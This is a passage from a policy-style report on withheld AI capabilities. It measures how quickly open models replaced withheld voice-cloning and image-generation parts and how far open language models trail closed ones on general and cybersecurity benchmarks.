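Mistral gave no reason for the omission in its announcement or in the model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. In both, it directs people who want other voices to its own platform. Mistral charged $0.016 per thousand characters to use the model through its API, so leaving out the encoder protected a source of income, though the company may also have been worried about impersonation. Kyutai's stated motive was consent, but there is not enough evidence to classify Mistral's decision as a safety measure.

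People who downloaded the model got 20 preset voices and a licence for non-commercial use only. According to Mistral, the licence is restricted because the recordings used for those voices carry the same restriction. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reported that developers on Reddit and other forums complained about the lack of custom voices and about the licence, since earlier Voxtral models had allowed commercial use.

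The downloadable version of Voxtral TTS cannot clone voices, but this is easy to miss in the documents about it. Mistral's product documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, lists voice cloning as a feature and the weights as available, without separating the downloadable version from the paid one. Liu (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, announced the release of the weights and reported that native speakers preferred the model to a fast ElevenLabs model in 68.4 per cent of comparisons, but those comparisons used cloned voices. A researcher compiling release dates from documents like these could easily record this as an open release of voice cloning.

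An outside workaround for the encoder missing from Mistral's Voxtral existed by late May 2026, two months after the model's release. Towards Data Science's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* describes the result as approximate cloning, so the workaround restores only some of what Mistral withheld. Whether to count the lag as two months depends on how closely the cloned voice must match the original.

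Few impersonators would have needed to wait for the missing part, because Qwen3-TTS had come out two months earlier with every part included. It needs no more audio than the incomplete release and has a more permissive licence.

Mistral has since stopped offering its newest speech models for public download. It launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026, and Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) noted that this was the first Voxtral generation with no downloadable model. Customers use Mistral's paid interface or contact its sales team about running the whole system on their own servers. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* advertises a professional cloning service that works from 30 minutes of recordings. Eleven days after the launch, Mistral marked the March model as deprecated, meaning developers should not use it for new projects.

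For people who run models at home, the closed release of Voxtral 3 mostly meant choosing another model. In *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, Bartlett (2026) left it off a list of speech models to download and suggested starting with Qwen3-TTS.

### Chameleon and Anole

Meta also left image generation out of the public version of Chameleon, a model it released in June 2024. Chameleon handles text and pictures as a single sequence, and Meta had trained it to produce both. Meta acknowledged in general terms that risks remained, but did not name a particular misuse. Researchers could still give the model pictures and text together and get written answers.

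A research group called GAIR restored Chameleon's image generation in about three weeks. It built its model, Anole, from Chameleon and released it openly. *ANOLE* reports that the model produces high-quality images and can mix them with text, and that the work needed relatively little data.

Chameleon is only a rough comparison for the speech models, because Meta withheld an ability of the main network, image generation, while ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral each withheld a separate component. That may be why restoring it took only weeks. The ability was also not entirely new. Open image generators such as Stable Diffusion had been available since 2022, and as *ANOLE* notes, some open models already combined text with pictures by attaching a separate image generator. Meta had withheld a neater method that used a single network, which matters to researchers but probably not much to someone who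 wants to make a fake photograph.

### VibeVoice, withdrawn after release

Microsoft published VibeVoice and later withdrew it, rather than withholding it from the start. It released the model on 25 August 2025, more than two and a half years after announcing VALL-E, which it kept in-house. VibeVoice generates up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers, and users could supply recordings for it to imitate.

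On 5 September, eleven days after the release, Microsoft removed the code. According to the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The log contains no details of what they had done. It records the removal of the code but not of the weights.

By then it was too late to take the model back because other people had kept copies. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* still counted VibeVoice among the open-weight models in 2026. After a withdrawal, users only have to find a copy, rather than wait for somebody to build another model as they must when a developer withholds one. It therefore makes little sense to measure a replacement lag for VibeVoice.

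Withdrawing VibeVoice may still have had some effect, since some people who came across it in October would have found the code gone and looked no further. Microsoft was also responding to misuse it had seen, while ByteDance and Kyutai had to guess what people might do. But determined users kept their access, and those who missed the release could use Chatterbox or CSM, which were already out.

Microsoft regretted publishing a voice cloner in full. Its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on 3 December 2025, comes with preset voices, which is much the same compromise ByteDance and Kyutai had made. Two weeks later Microsoft added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 English styles, and promised more.

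### How quickly outsiders replace a missing part

The table compares the releases that lacked a part from the start, including Bark. The lag is the time from the release to the first known replacement for the missing part made by someone other than the developer. The last column names an open model that could already clone voices on the day of release.

| Release | What the developer kept back | Outside replacement | Lag | Open voice cloner already available |
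|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark, April 2023 | Cloning from a user's recording | GitMylo's addition | One month | TorToise |
| Chameleon, June 2024 | Image generation | Anole | About three weeks | Not applicable |
| MegaTTS3, March 2025 | Audio encoder | ACoderPassBy's encoder | About four months | F5-TTS |
| Kyutai TTS, July 2025 | Voice-embedding model | None known | 17 months so far | CSM |
| Voxtral TTS, March 2026 | Audio encoder | Approximate workaround | Two months at most, for rough cloning | Qwen3-TTS |

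The lag is zero for all four speech models if any open model that clones voices counts as a replacement. In each case, the quicker option for an impersonator was to download a different model. The longer lags apply to people who wanted one particular model, perhaps because they liked its sound or needed its speed.

These cases probably make rebuilding look quicker and more reliable than it is. A missing part attracts attention when somebody replaces it, but a hobbyist who gives up after a few weekends usually leaves nothing to find. There may also be many speech models with preset voices that nobody tried to extend, and a search for replacements would miss them.

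The three full replacements, for Bark, Chameleon and MegaTTS3, took an average of just under two months. The one known failure is Kyutai TTS, whose missing part has not been replaced after 17 months. Including it raises the average to nearly six months, and that figure will keep rising until someone replaces the part. An average of four cases means very little in itself, but the increase shows how much a single failure can change it.

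A fair study of missing parts would list every partial release on the day it came out, so that nobody could later leave one out because nothing interesting had happened to it. It would follow all of them for a fixed period and count the unreplaced parts as still missing. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, recording that each one survived for at least a certain time.

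Even a complete list of these releases would not show how hard the missing parts are to rebuild, because people also need a reason to try. Popularity alone doesn't seem to be enough. Hugging Face listed about 151,000 monthly downloads for Kyutai TTS, 87,000 for Voxtral TTS and 1,900 for MegaTTS3, though the counts may cover different months. MegaTTS3 had the fewest downloads, but it is the only one of the three for which an outsider is known to have supplied a full replacement. The download counts for the other two suggest that many people find a speech model useful even if they can't add voices to it.

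Kyutai's voice-embedding model may have stayed missing because it is difficult to replace, or because people who wanted to clone voices used CSM, and later Pocket TTS, and never tried to replace it. Separating the two explanations would require a speech model released without its encoder when no open alternative existed. None of these releases meets that condition, because TorToise has been available since March 2022, before any of them.

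In Kyutai's own French tests, Kyutai TTS scored 78.7 for speaker similarity. Dia, the only open competitor with a French result, scored 61.1 and got about one word in seven wrong. The better of two ElevenLabs models scored 63.8. XTTS-v2 could also clone French speakers, but Kyutai did not include it in the comparison. If the scores reflect what listeners hear, withholding the voice-embedding model may have kept impersonators from making noticeably better French clones, at least until another open model matched Kyutai TTS.

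## Tests of whether the replacements match the withheld models

Kyutai could run its own model and its open rivals on the same sentences, but outsiders cannot do that with VALL-E or Voicebox. Researchers usually judge whether an open model is as good by comparing its scores with those the company published for the same test.

*MaskGCT* (2024), which describes an open voice cloner of that name, compared it with withheld models in several indirect ways. Its developers rebuilt VALL-E with an open toolkit and tested the copy. For Voicebox, they took scores from another group's paper and asked for audio samples to play to listeners. But a rebuilt model may be worse than the original, and requested samples cover only the sentences that someone agrees to generate.

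"VALL-E" in a table of results can mean different models. *Pseudo-Autoregressive Neural Codec Language Models for Efficient Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) compares three versions of VALL-E, each trained on a different speech dataset. The scores for two of them come from earlier papers, and the third is a reproduction from open code.

### Measuring words, voices and opinions

The word error rate, the usual measure of intelligibility, counts three kinds of mistake in a speech recogniser's transcript of the generated audio:

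word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words intended

Suppose the intended sentence is "Please move the money to my other account today" and the recogniser writes "Please move money to my other count today". One of the nine words is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 2/9, or 22 per cent. Recognisers also make mistakes on real recordings, and Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 2.2 per cent for real speech. Chen and colleagues noticed that their recogniser could transcribe a rare word such as "quokkas" correctly in one cloned voice and as "Cocos" in another.

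For speaker similarity, the speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If each list had only two numbers, say (3, 4) for the speaker and (5, 0) for the clone, the score would be (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The maximum is 1, but VALL-E's 0.580 should be compared with 0.754, the average for pairs of real recordings of the same person in Microsoft's test.

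Most of the published scores come from two test sets. One is LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, from which Microsoft and Meta both used clips of 4 to 10 seconds. The model receives three seconds of a speaker's voice from one clip and generates speech from the text of another. In an easier version, it receives the first three seconds of a clip and generates the rest. VALL-E's word error rate falls from 5.9 to 3.8 per cent in this version, partly because the score includes the three seconds of real speech. ByteDance compiled the other set to test its withheld model, Seed-TTS. This set has 1,088 English samples from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and 2,020 Chinese samples from the DiDiSpeech collection.

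In listening tests, people rate how closely a voice clone resembles the speaker, from 1 to 5, or how much better or worse it sounds than another clip, from −3 to +3. The panels are small. Microsoft tested VALL-E with 6 people on the first scale and 12 on the second, while Chen and colleagues used 20 native speakers for each language and told them to wear studio headphones.

Le and colleagues warn that opinion scores are not comparable across papers, and the scores for YourTTS, the older open model, support this warning. Microsoft's listeners rated its voice likeness 3.45, and Meta's rated it 3.19. Scores for real speech also differed, with 4.5 from Microsoft's panel and 4.01 from Meta's.

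### Scores on audiobook clips

The table gives results on LibriSpeech, with the score for real recordings in brackets. CosyVoice is an open model from July 2024.

| Model | Voice sample | Recogniser | Word error rate, per cent | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (withheld) | 3 seconds | HuBERT | 5.9 (2.2) | 0.580 (0.754) |
| Voicebox (withheld) | 3 seconds | HuBERT | 1.9 (2.2) | 0.662 (0.754) |
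| VALL-E 2 (withheld) | 4–10 seconds | Conformer | 1.5 (1.6) | 0.643 (0.779) |
| CosyVoice (open) | Clip from a published list | Whisper | 3.59 (2.23) | 0.66 (0.69) |
| F5-TTS (open) | Clip from a published list | Whisper | 2.42 (2.23) | 0.66 (0.69) |

The open models' scores come from 1,127 clips that Chen and colleagues selected. They published the list because most earlier developers had not said which voice sample they paired with each sentence, making a fair comparison difficult.

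VALL-E's similarity score is also slightly inflated. Microsoft passed the voice sample through VALL-E's codec before comparing it with the clone, so both recordings carried traces of the codec. Le and colleagues argue for using the original recording instead, which lowers VALL-E's score in the continuation test from 0.508 to 0.452. CosyVoice and F5-TTS both beat VALL-E's 0.580 even when their clones are compared with the original recording, and both make far fewer word errors, so their lead is clear.

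F5-TTS and Voicebox are much closer. Their reported similarity scores are about equal, and Voicebox has the lower word error rate, 1.9 per cent against 2.42, but the two teams used different speech recognisers. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same F5-TTS audio with HuBERT, the recogniser Meta used, the rate fell to 2.09 per cent. They had generated that audio from text with punctuation and capital letters, unlike ordinary LibriSpeech text. When they generated the clips again from plain text, the HuBERT rate was 2.16 per cent, which is the fairest figure to compare with Voicebox's 1.9. By that measure, F5-TTS makes about one more error than Voicebox in every 400 words.

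Even that small difference depends on the vocoder, the last stage of the model. With BigVGAN, another ready-made vocoder, F5-TTS had a word error rate of 2.03 per cent on plain text and 1.81 per cent on punctuated text, with a similarity of 0.67 on both. The two sets of clips may also differ in difficulty, since HuBERT made errors on 1.86 per cent of the words in Chen and colleagues' real recordings and 2.2 per cent in Meta's. F5-TTS therefore roughly matched Voicebox on this test in October 2024, but the scores are too close to show which is better.

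Chen and colleagues also tested their rebuilt version of E2 TTS, Microsoft's simplification of Voicebox. Its similarity score was 0.69, higher than that of F5-TTS, but its word error rate was 2.95 per cent. A developer can apparently improve likeness while making speech less clear, so a replacement should match the withheld model on both scores.

The choice of speech recogniser matters most for VALL-E 2. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports a word error rate of 1.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues list the same model at 2.44 per cent, a figure from a later paper on a different system. Both sources give a similarity score of 0.643, so probably the audio was the same and only the recogniser changed. VALL-E 2 beats Voicebox if its error rate is 1.5 per cent but loses to it at 2.44 per cent. If 2.44 per cent is the better comparison, F5-TTS matched VALL-E 2 on both error rate and similarity four months after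 Microsoft's paper.

### Scores on ByteDance's test set

Seed-TTS has two entries in the next table because ByteDance described a standard version and one that generates a whole clip at once. The figures are error rates in per cent, taken from Chen and colleagues and from *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.06 | 1.26 |
| Seed-TTS, standard (withheld) | 2.25 | 1.12 |
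| Seed-TTS, whole clip at once (withheld) | 1.73 | 1.18 |
| MaskGCT (open) | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| F5-TTS (open) | 1.83 | 1.56 |
| Qwen3-TTS, best English version (open) | 1.24 | 0.77 |

The open model F5-TTS made fewer word errors in English than the standard version of Seed-TTS, ByteDance's withheld model, four months after ByteDance described it. In January 2026, about 19 months after that description, Qwen3-TTS made fewer errors than both versions of Seed-TTS in both English and Chinese.

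Seed-TTS keeps a large lead in voice likeness. Its whole-clip version scored 0.790 in English, against 0.717 for MaskGCT and 0.67 for F5-TTS. Qwen's developers measured only word errors on this set, so their result does not show whether Qwen3-TTS caught up in likeness. The 19-month lag for Seed-TTS therefore applies only to word errors.

The speaker-recognition model also gave the clone a higher score for similarity to the sample (0.790) than it gave real recordings of the same person (0.73). This is probably because a clone copies the microphone, room and mood of the sample, which vary between real recordings. Above a certain level, a higher score may no longer mean a more convincing impersonation.

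Qwen's developers measured likeness on a separate set covering ten languages, comparing their models with two commercial services. Their main model scored 0.775 in English, against 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs, and it also led in the other nine languages. It had a lower word error rate than both services in five languages. The developers report six, but that counts the best of four Qwen versions in each language.

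Voxtral TTS's score of 1.23 per cent on ByteDance's English set cannot be fairly compared with Qwen3-TTS's similar score, because Mistral used its own transcription model. Mistral also used a different speaker-recognition model from Chen and colleagues, so Voxtral's similarity score of 0.628 cannot be ranked against the scores above. On Mistral's similarity measure, Voxtral was clearly ahead of two ElevenLabs models, which scored 0.392 and 0.413.

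### What listeners preferred

Listener panels differ between papers, so the fairest way to compare their results is by the gap between each model and real speech in the same test. The table gives the clone's score minus the score for real recordings, so a positive number means that listeners rated the clone higher.

| Model | Test recordings | Likeness | Naturalness or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
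| VALL-E (withheld) | LibriSpeech | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Voicebox (withheld) | LibriSpeech | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| VALL-E 2 (withheld) | LibriSpeech | +0.48 | +0.03 |
| CosyVoice (open) | ByteDance's English set | −0.27 | +0.02 |
| F5-TTS (open) | ByteDance's English set | −0.02 | +0.31 |

Meta's quality figure comes from separate ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, while the others in that column come from direct comparisons, so small differences mean little. Recording quality also affects the scores. F5-TTS may have beaten real speech because its generated clips were cleaner than the volunteers' home recordings, which can be noisy. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for VALL-E's slight lead over real speech on VCTK, a set of recordings from 108 English speakers with varied accents.

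Microsoft claimed "human parity" for VALL-E 2 based on results like these. The LibriSpeech test had only 40 clips, one from each speaker. On VCTK, listeners rated the standard version's likeness at 4.42 when it had about three seconds of audio to work from, close to the 4.47 they gave real speech. When the model and the listeners both had about ten seconds, real speech scored 4.74 and the clone scored 3.95, though a variant that predicts two codes at a time scored 4.26. The claim therefore holds for short samples of read speech but not for every condition Microsoft tested.

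Mistral ran the test in which listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4 per cent of comparisons. According to Liu, native speakers judged clones of two well-known people in each of nine languages without knowing which model had made them. The preference for Voxtral ranged from 87.8 per cent in Spanish to 49.4 per cent in Dutch, which is effectively a tie, and was 60.8 per cent in English.

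Stronger models than ElevenLabs Flash were also available for comparison. In a separate Mistral test with preset voices, Voxtral won 55.4 per cent of comparisons with ElevenLabs v3 when the models had to infer the emotion from the text, and 51 per cent when testers specified it. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, it won only 37.1 and 35.4 per cent respectively. ElevenLabs v3 did better with listeners than ElevenLabs Flash, even though ElevenLabs Flash scored better on most automatic measures. Mistral concluded that developers need both listener tests and automatic measures.

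In an independent ranking from July 2026 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, developers don't choose which models theirs are compared with. The firm plays people two clips without naming the models and converts their choices into an Elo score, a rating also used in chess. According to *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), the Qwen model of that name led on 16 July with 1,237 points from 1,427 samples. Its lead over Simba 3.2 was within the margin of error.

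That ranking uses each provider's own voices, matched for gender and accent. It is good evidence of which service sounds best reading a text, but a model could do well in it without being able to copy a stranger's voice. The downloadable version of Voxtral, for example, can't copy a stranger's voice but could still be included in the ranking.

### VALL-E rebuilt with 221 hours of speech

*VALL E Revisited*, a replication of Microsoft's model by a small team from the company Daisys AI and Leiden University, describes its output as high-quality and provides samples to compare with Microsoft's. It reports no word error rate, similarity score or listener rating that would show how closely the two models match. It also doesn't report the cost in money or computing time, only the amount of audio used. That was 221 hours of bilingual audio, about one hour for every 270 that Microsoft used.

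The replication was also easy to get wrong. A mask controls which parts of the sequence the network can use, and the speech was unintelligible unless the team applied the same mask during generation as during training. Cautious sampling settings made the voice slow and full of pauses. The model's predictions became slightly less accurate towards the end of a sequence. The team got a working model, but there is no basis for saying it equalled VALL-E.

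Later results suggest that by late 2024, better methods had removed much of the advantage Microsoft gained from training VALL-E on 60,000 hours of audio. Chen and colleagues trained a small F5-TTS on 585 hours of English from many speakers. After about 40 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, it reached a word error rate of 2.20 per cent and a similarity of 0.60 on their audiobook clips. Both are better than VALL-E's published scores, with about a hundredth of the audio. Microsoft also found that VALL-E 2 performed almost as well on LibriSpeech when trained on 10,000 hours as on 50,000.

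### The lag by three standards

With these results, the replacement of VALL-E and Voicebox can be dated by quality as well as by availability. The third row uses the gap between the model's speech and real speech in each paper's own listening test.

| Standard for the open model | Lag after VALL-E | Lag after Voicebox |
|---|---|---|
| Clones voices at all | Zero (TorToise) | Zero (TorToise) |
| Roughly equal or better scores on audiobook clips | 18 to 21 months (CosyVoice) | 16 months (F5-TTS) |
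| Equal or better listener ratings | 21 months (F5-TTS) | 13 to 16 months (CosyVoice) |

Voicebox's lead over CosyVoice is given as a range because the CosyVoice paper dates from July 2024, while Chen and colleagues' test shows only that the weights were public by that October. The evidence that CosyVoice matches Voicebox in listener ratings is also weak. Its likeness score was 0.03 points closer to that of real speech than Voicebox's was, a difference much smaller than the margin of error in Meta's test. F5-TTS gives a clearer estimate of the lead, at 16 months.

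Judged by listeners' ratings, open models took less time to match Voicebox than VALL-E, even though Voicebox has better automatic scores. Voicebox was easier to match because Meta's listeners rated it further below real speech than Microsoft's listeners rated VALL-E. That difference is probably due more to who the listeners were than to the quality of the models.

The quality-based lags are upper limits too. XTTS-v2 and VoiceCraft came out before CosyVoice, and either may have equalled VALL-E on audiobook clips. If XTTS-v2 did, the quality-based lag falls to ten months. Plachtaa's copy could reduce it to seven months, but the same design can give worse results when trained on less or poorer data.

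### How much a fraudster needs

None of the three test collections (LibriSpeech, VCTK and ByteDance's set) closely resembles a fraudulent phone call, because the speakers mostly read aloud. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that VALL-E's training data lacked variety in accents and speaking styles. VALL-E's likeness rating fell from 4.38 on LibriSpeech to 3.81 on VCTK, while the rating for real speech fell only from 4.5 to 4.29. An open model that matches VALL-E on audiobooks could still be better or worse than VALL-E at an anxious conversation in a strong accent.

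Telephone audio could also change the result in either direction. Many calls discard high frequencies, which might hide flaws that a listener would notice through studio headphones, but a fraudster who has recorded the target over the phone starts with a poorer sample. Testing the withheld and open models over the same phone line would settle this, though it would require the withheld model or its audio.

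Choosing the best of several attempts narrows the difference between models. When Microsoft retrained VALL-E for comparison with VALL-E 2, a single attempt at each sentence gave a word error rate of 3.1 per cent and a similarity of 0.633. Generating five attempts and keeping the best gave 0.8 per cent and 0.676, while VALL-E 2 reached 0.7 per cent and 0.687 by the same method. Someone preparing a fake voicemail can pick the best attempt by ear, so a mediocre model may be adequate for recorded messages. Choosing between attempts is much harder in a live conversation, where the reply has to come at once.

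Many impersonators don't need a replacement as good as the withheld model. In Microsoft's first test, listeners rated YourTTS only 0.12 points below VALL-E for naturalness, on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap in likeness to the real speaker was much larger, with YourTTS scoring 3.45 and VALL-E 4.38, but the listeners had the speaker's real voice for comparison. Someone who answers an unexpected call usually has only a memory of the voice, and the line may be bad.

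## How far open models trail closed ones across many releases

Open voice cloners took between zero and 21 months to replace VALL-E, depending on the standard used. That range is wide and comes from a single technology, so it gives little idea of how long a developer could expect to keep another capability to itself. Language models offer more evidence because many companies release them and independent groups can run them on the same tests. Researchers usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service, if at all.

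### GPT-3 and its first open equivalents

In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on its language model GPT-3 but kept the weights, as Microsoft later did with VALL-E. Unlike Microsoft, it let outsiders use the model over the internet. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, examined GPT-3 and eight similar models to see how the capability spread. The AI company DeepMind built a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but kept its weights too. The first model with downloadable weights to match GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

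Even that figure depends on a loose definition of "open", since researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3 came out, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing held other developers back most, followed by a shortage of people who could train such large models. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B two years later, when hardware was more efficient and more tools were public. Costs on that scale help explain why an open equivalent of GPT-3 had to come from a company like Meta, while a hobbyist could build TorToise alone.

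Cottier also estimated how much sooner two groups would have finished their models if OpenAI had published the code it used to train GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, worked from December 2020 to February 2022 on GPT-NeoX-20B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3 that fell short of it. Cottier thought EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner with the code, with a 90 per cent interval of one to six months. Cottier thought Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks), because its engineers were more numerous and more experienced.

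Estimates like these separate the delay that withholding causes from the delay that would have occurred anyway, whereas release dates show only the total. Two weeks is about 2 per cent of 23 months, so if Cottier is right, keeping the code secret had almost no effect on how long people waited for OPT-175B. But publishing the weights would have cut the lag to zero. Measuring the delay a developer caused therefore requires specifying what it could have released instead.

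These numbers are Cottier's own judgement, and he called himself highly uncertain about them. Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the model part-time, which makes any estimate in months longer than it would be for a full-time team. His ranking of the causes may be more reliable than the exact figures. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up other developers. He estimated that if the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it had not been published, another developer would have needed six months to discover either one (90 per cent interval 1 to 18 months). That is far more than the two weeks he estimated for Meta and the code, and it fits Clark's point about the effect of simply announcing a capability.

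### A general index of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. In October 2025, it compared the best open and closed models over time and measured how much later open models reached each score. Since January 2023, open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months, which Epoch reports as three months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

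The gap varied widely around that average. The open Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 only after about 14 months. But Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since the start of the year. This time the researchers measured the gap for each day, by taking the best open model then available and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

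That is a lenient test, because an open model can pass it while scoring lower in 95 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind by the stricter rule, though the two models might count as level by the lenient one.

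The rise in the average lag from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The interval for the earlier average already extended beyond five months, and Epoch had changed its method slightly.

### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, either on purpose or because the questions turn up in their training data. The questions in a private benchmark are secret. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open models tune them harder for the public ones. Its index may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models.

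An analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 suggests that the understatement is large. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score on a benchmark to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. By mid-2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

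Part of the difference may come from how people run the tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse than it should. The analysis also relied on judgement about which results to include, because few benchmarks cover every important model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar contrast in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withheld from the public in April. GPT-5.5 is a closed model from OpenAI.

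| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (public) | School mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing faults in software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (public) | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
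| ExploitBench (public) | Turning known flaws into exploits | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |

All three models score above 90 per cent on the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out and makes GLM-5.2 look as if it has caught up. On software, GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public benchmark and by 38 on PortBench, the private one. PortBench may also be harder, so its secret questions may not explain all of the difference between those two gaps.

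Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's public models. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote.

To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

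new odds = old odds × 10^(extra points / 400)

A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 64 per cent of the time with 100 more points and 91 per cent of the time with 400 more. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind.

### British tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Its first published analysis of the gap between open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), found that the best recent open models performed like closed models four to seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

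AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. People with a technical background but little security experience can typically solve 18 of them, while eight usually require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

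The other kind of test is a simulated computer network in which a model must plan and complete a long series of steps by itself. One such network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest hacking models even when it was new. The seven-month figure therefore applies only to GLM-5.2, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on this test.

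AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not follow a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success on them does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

Later that month AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had announced on 16 July and planned to release openly by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, so an open developer had caught up with the four public closed models in finishing at least once. Only closed models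 finished in more than half of their attempts, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone on a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with a weaker open model. Comparing scores at equal length does not account for this advantage.

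### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organisations received access to check their own software and open-source systems. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months.

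OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on 23 April, and made it available to the public with safeguards against misuse. AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. It is less certain whether GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, because CAISI's scores put it ahead on hacking puzzles but well behind on ExploitBench.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while the partner organisations received a stronger one. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. On Epoch's index of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, the stronger version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), compared with two or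 three months for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain.

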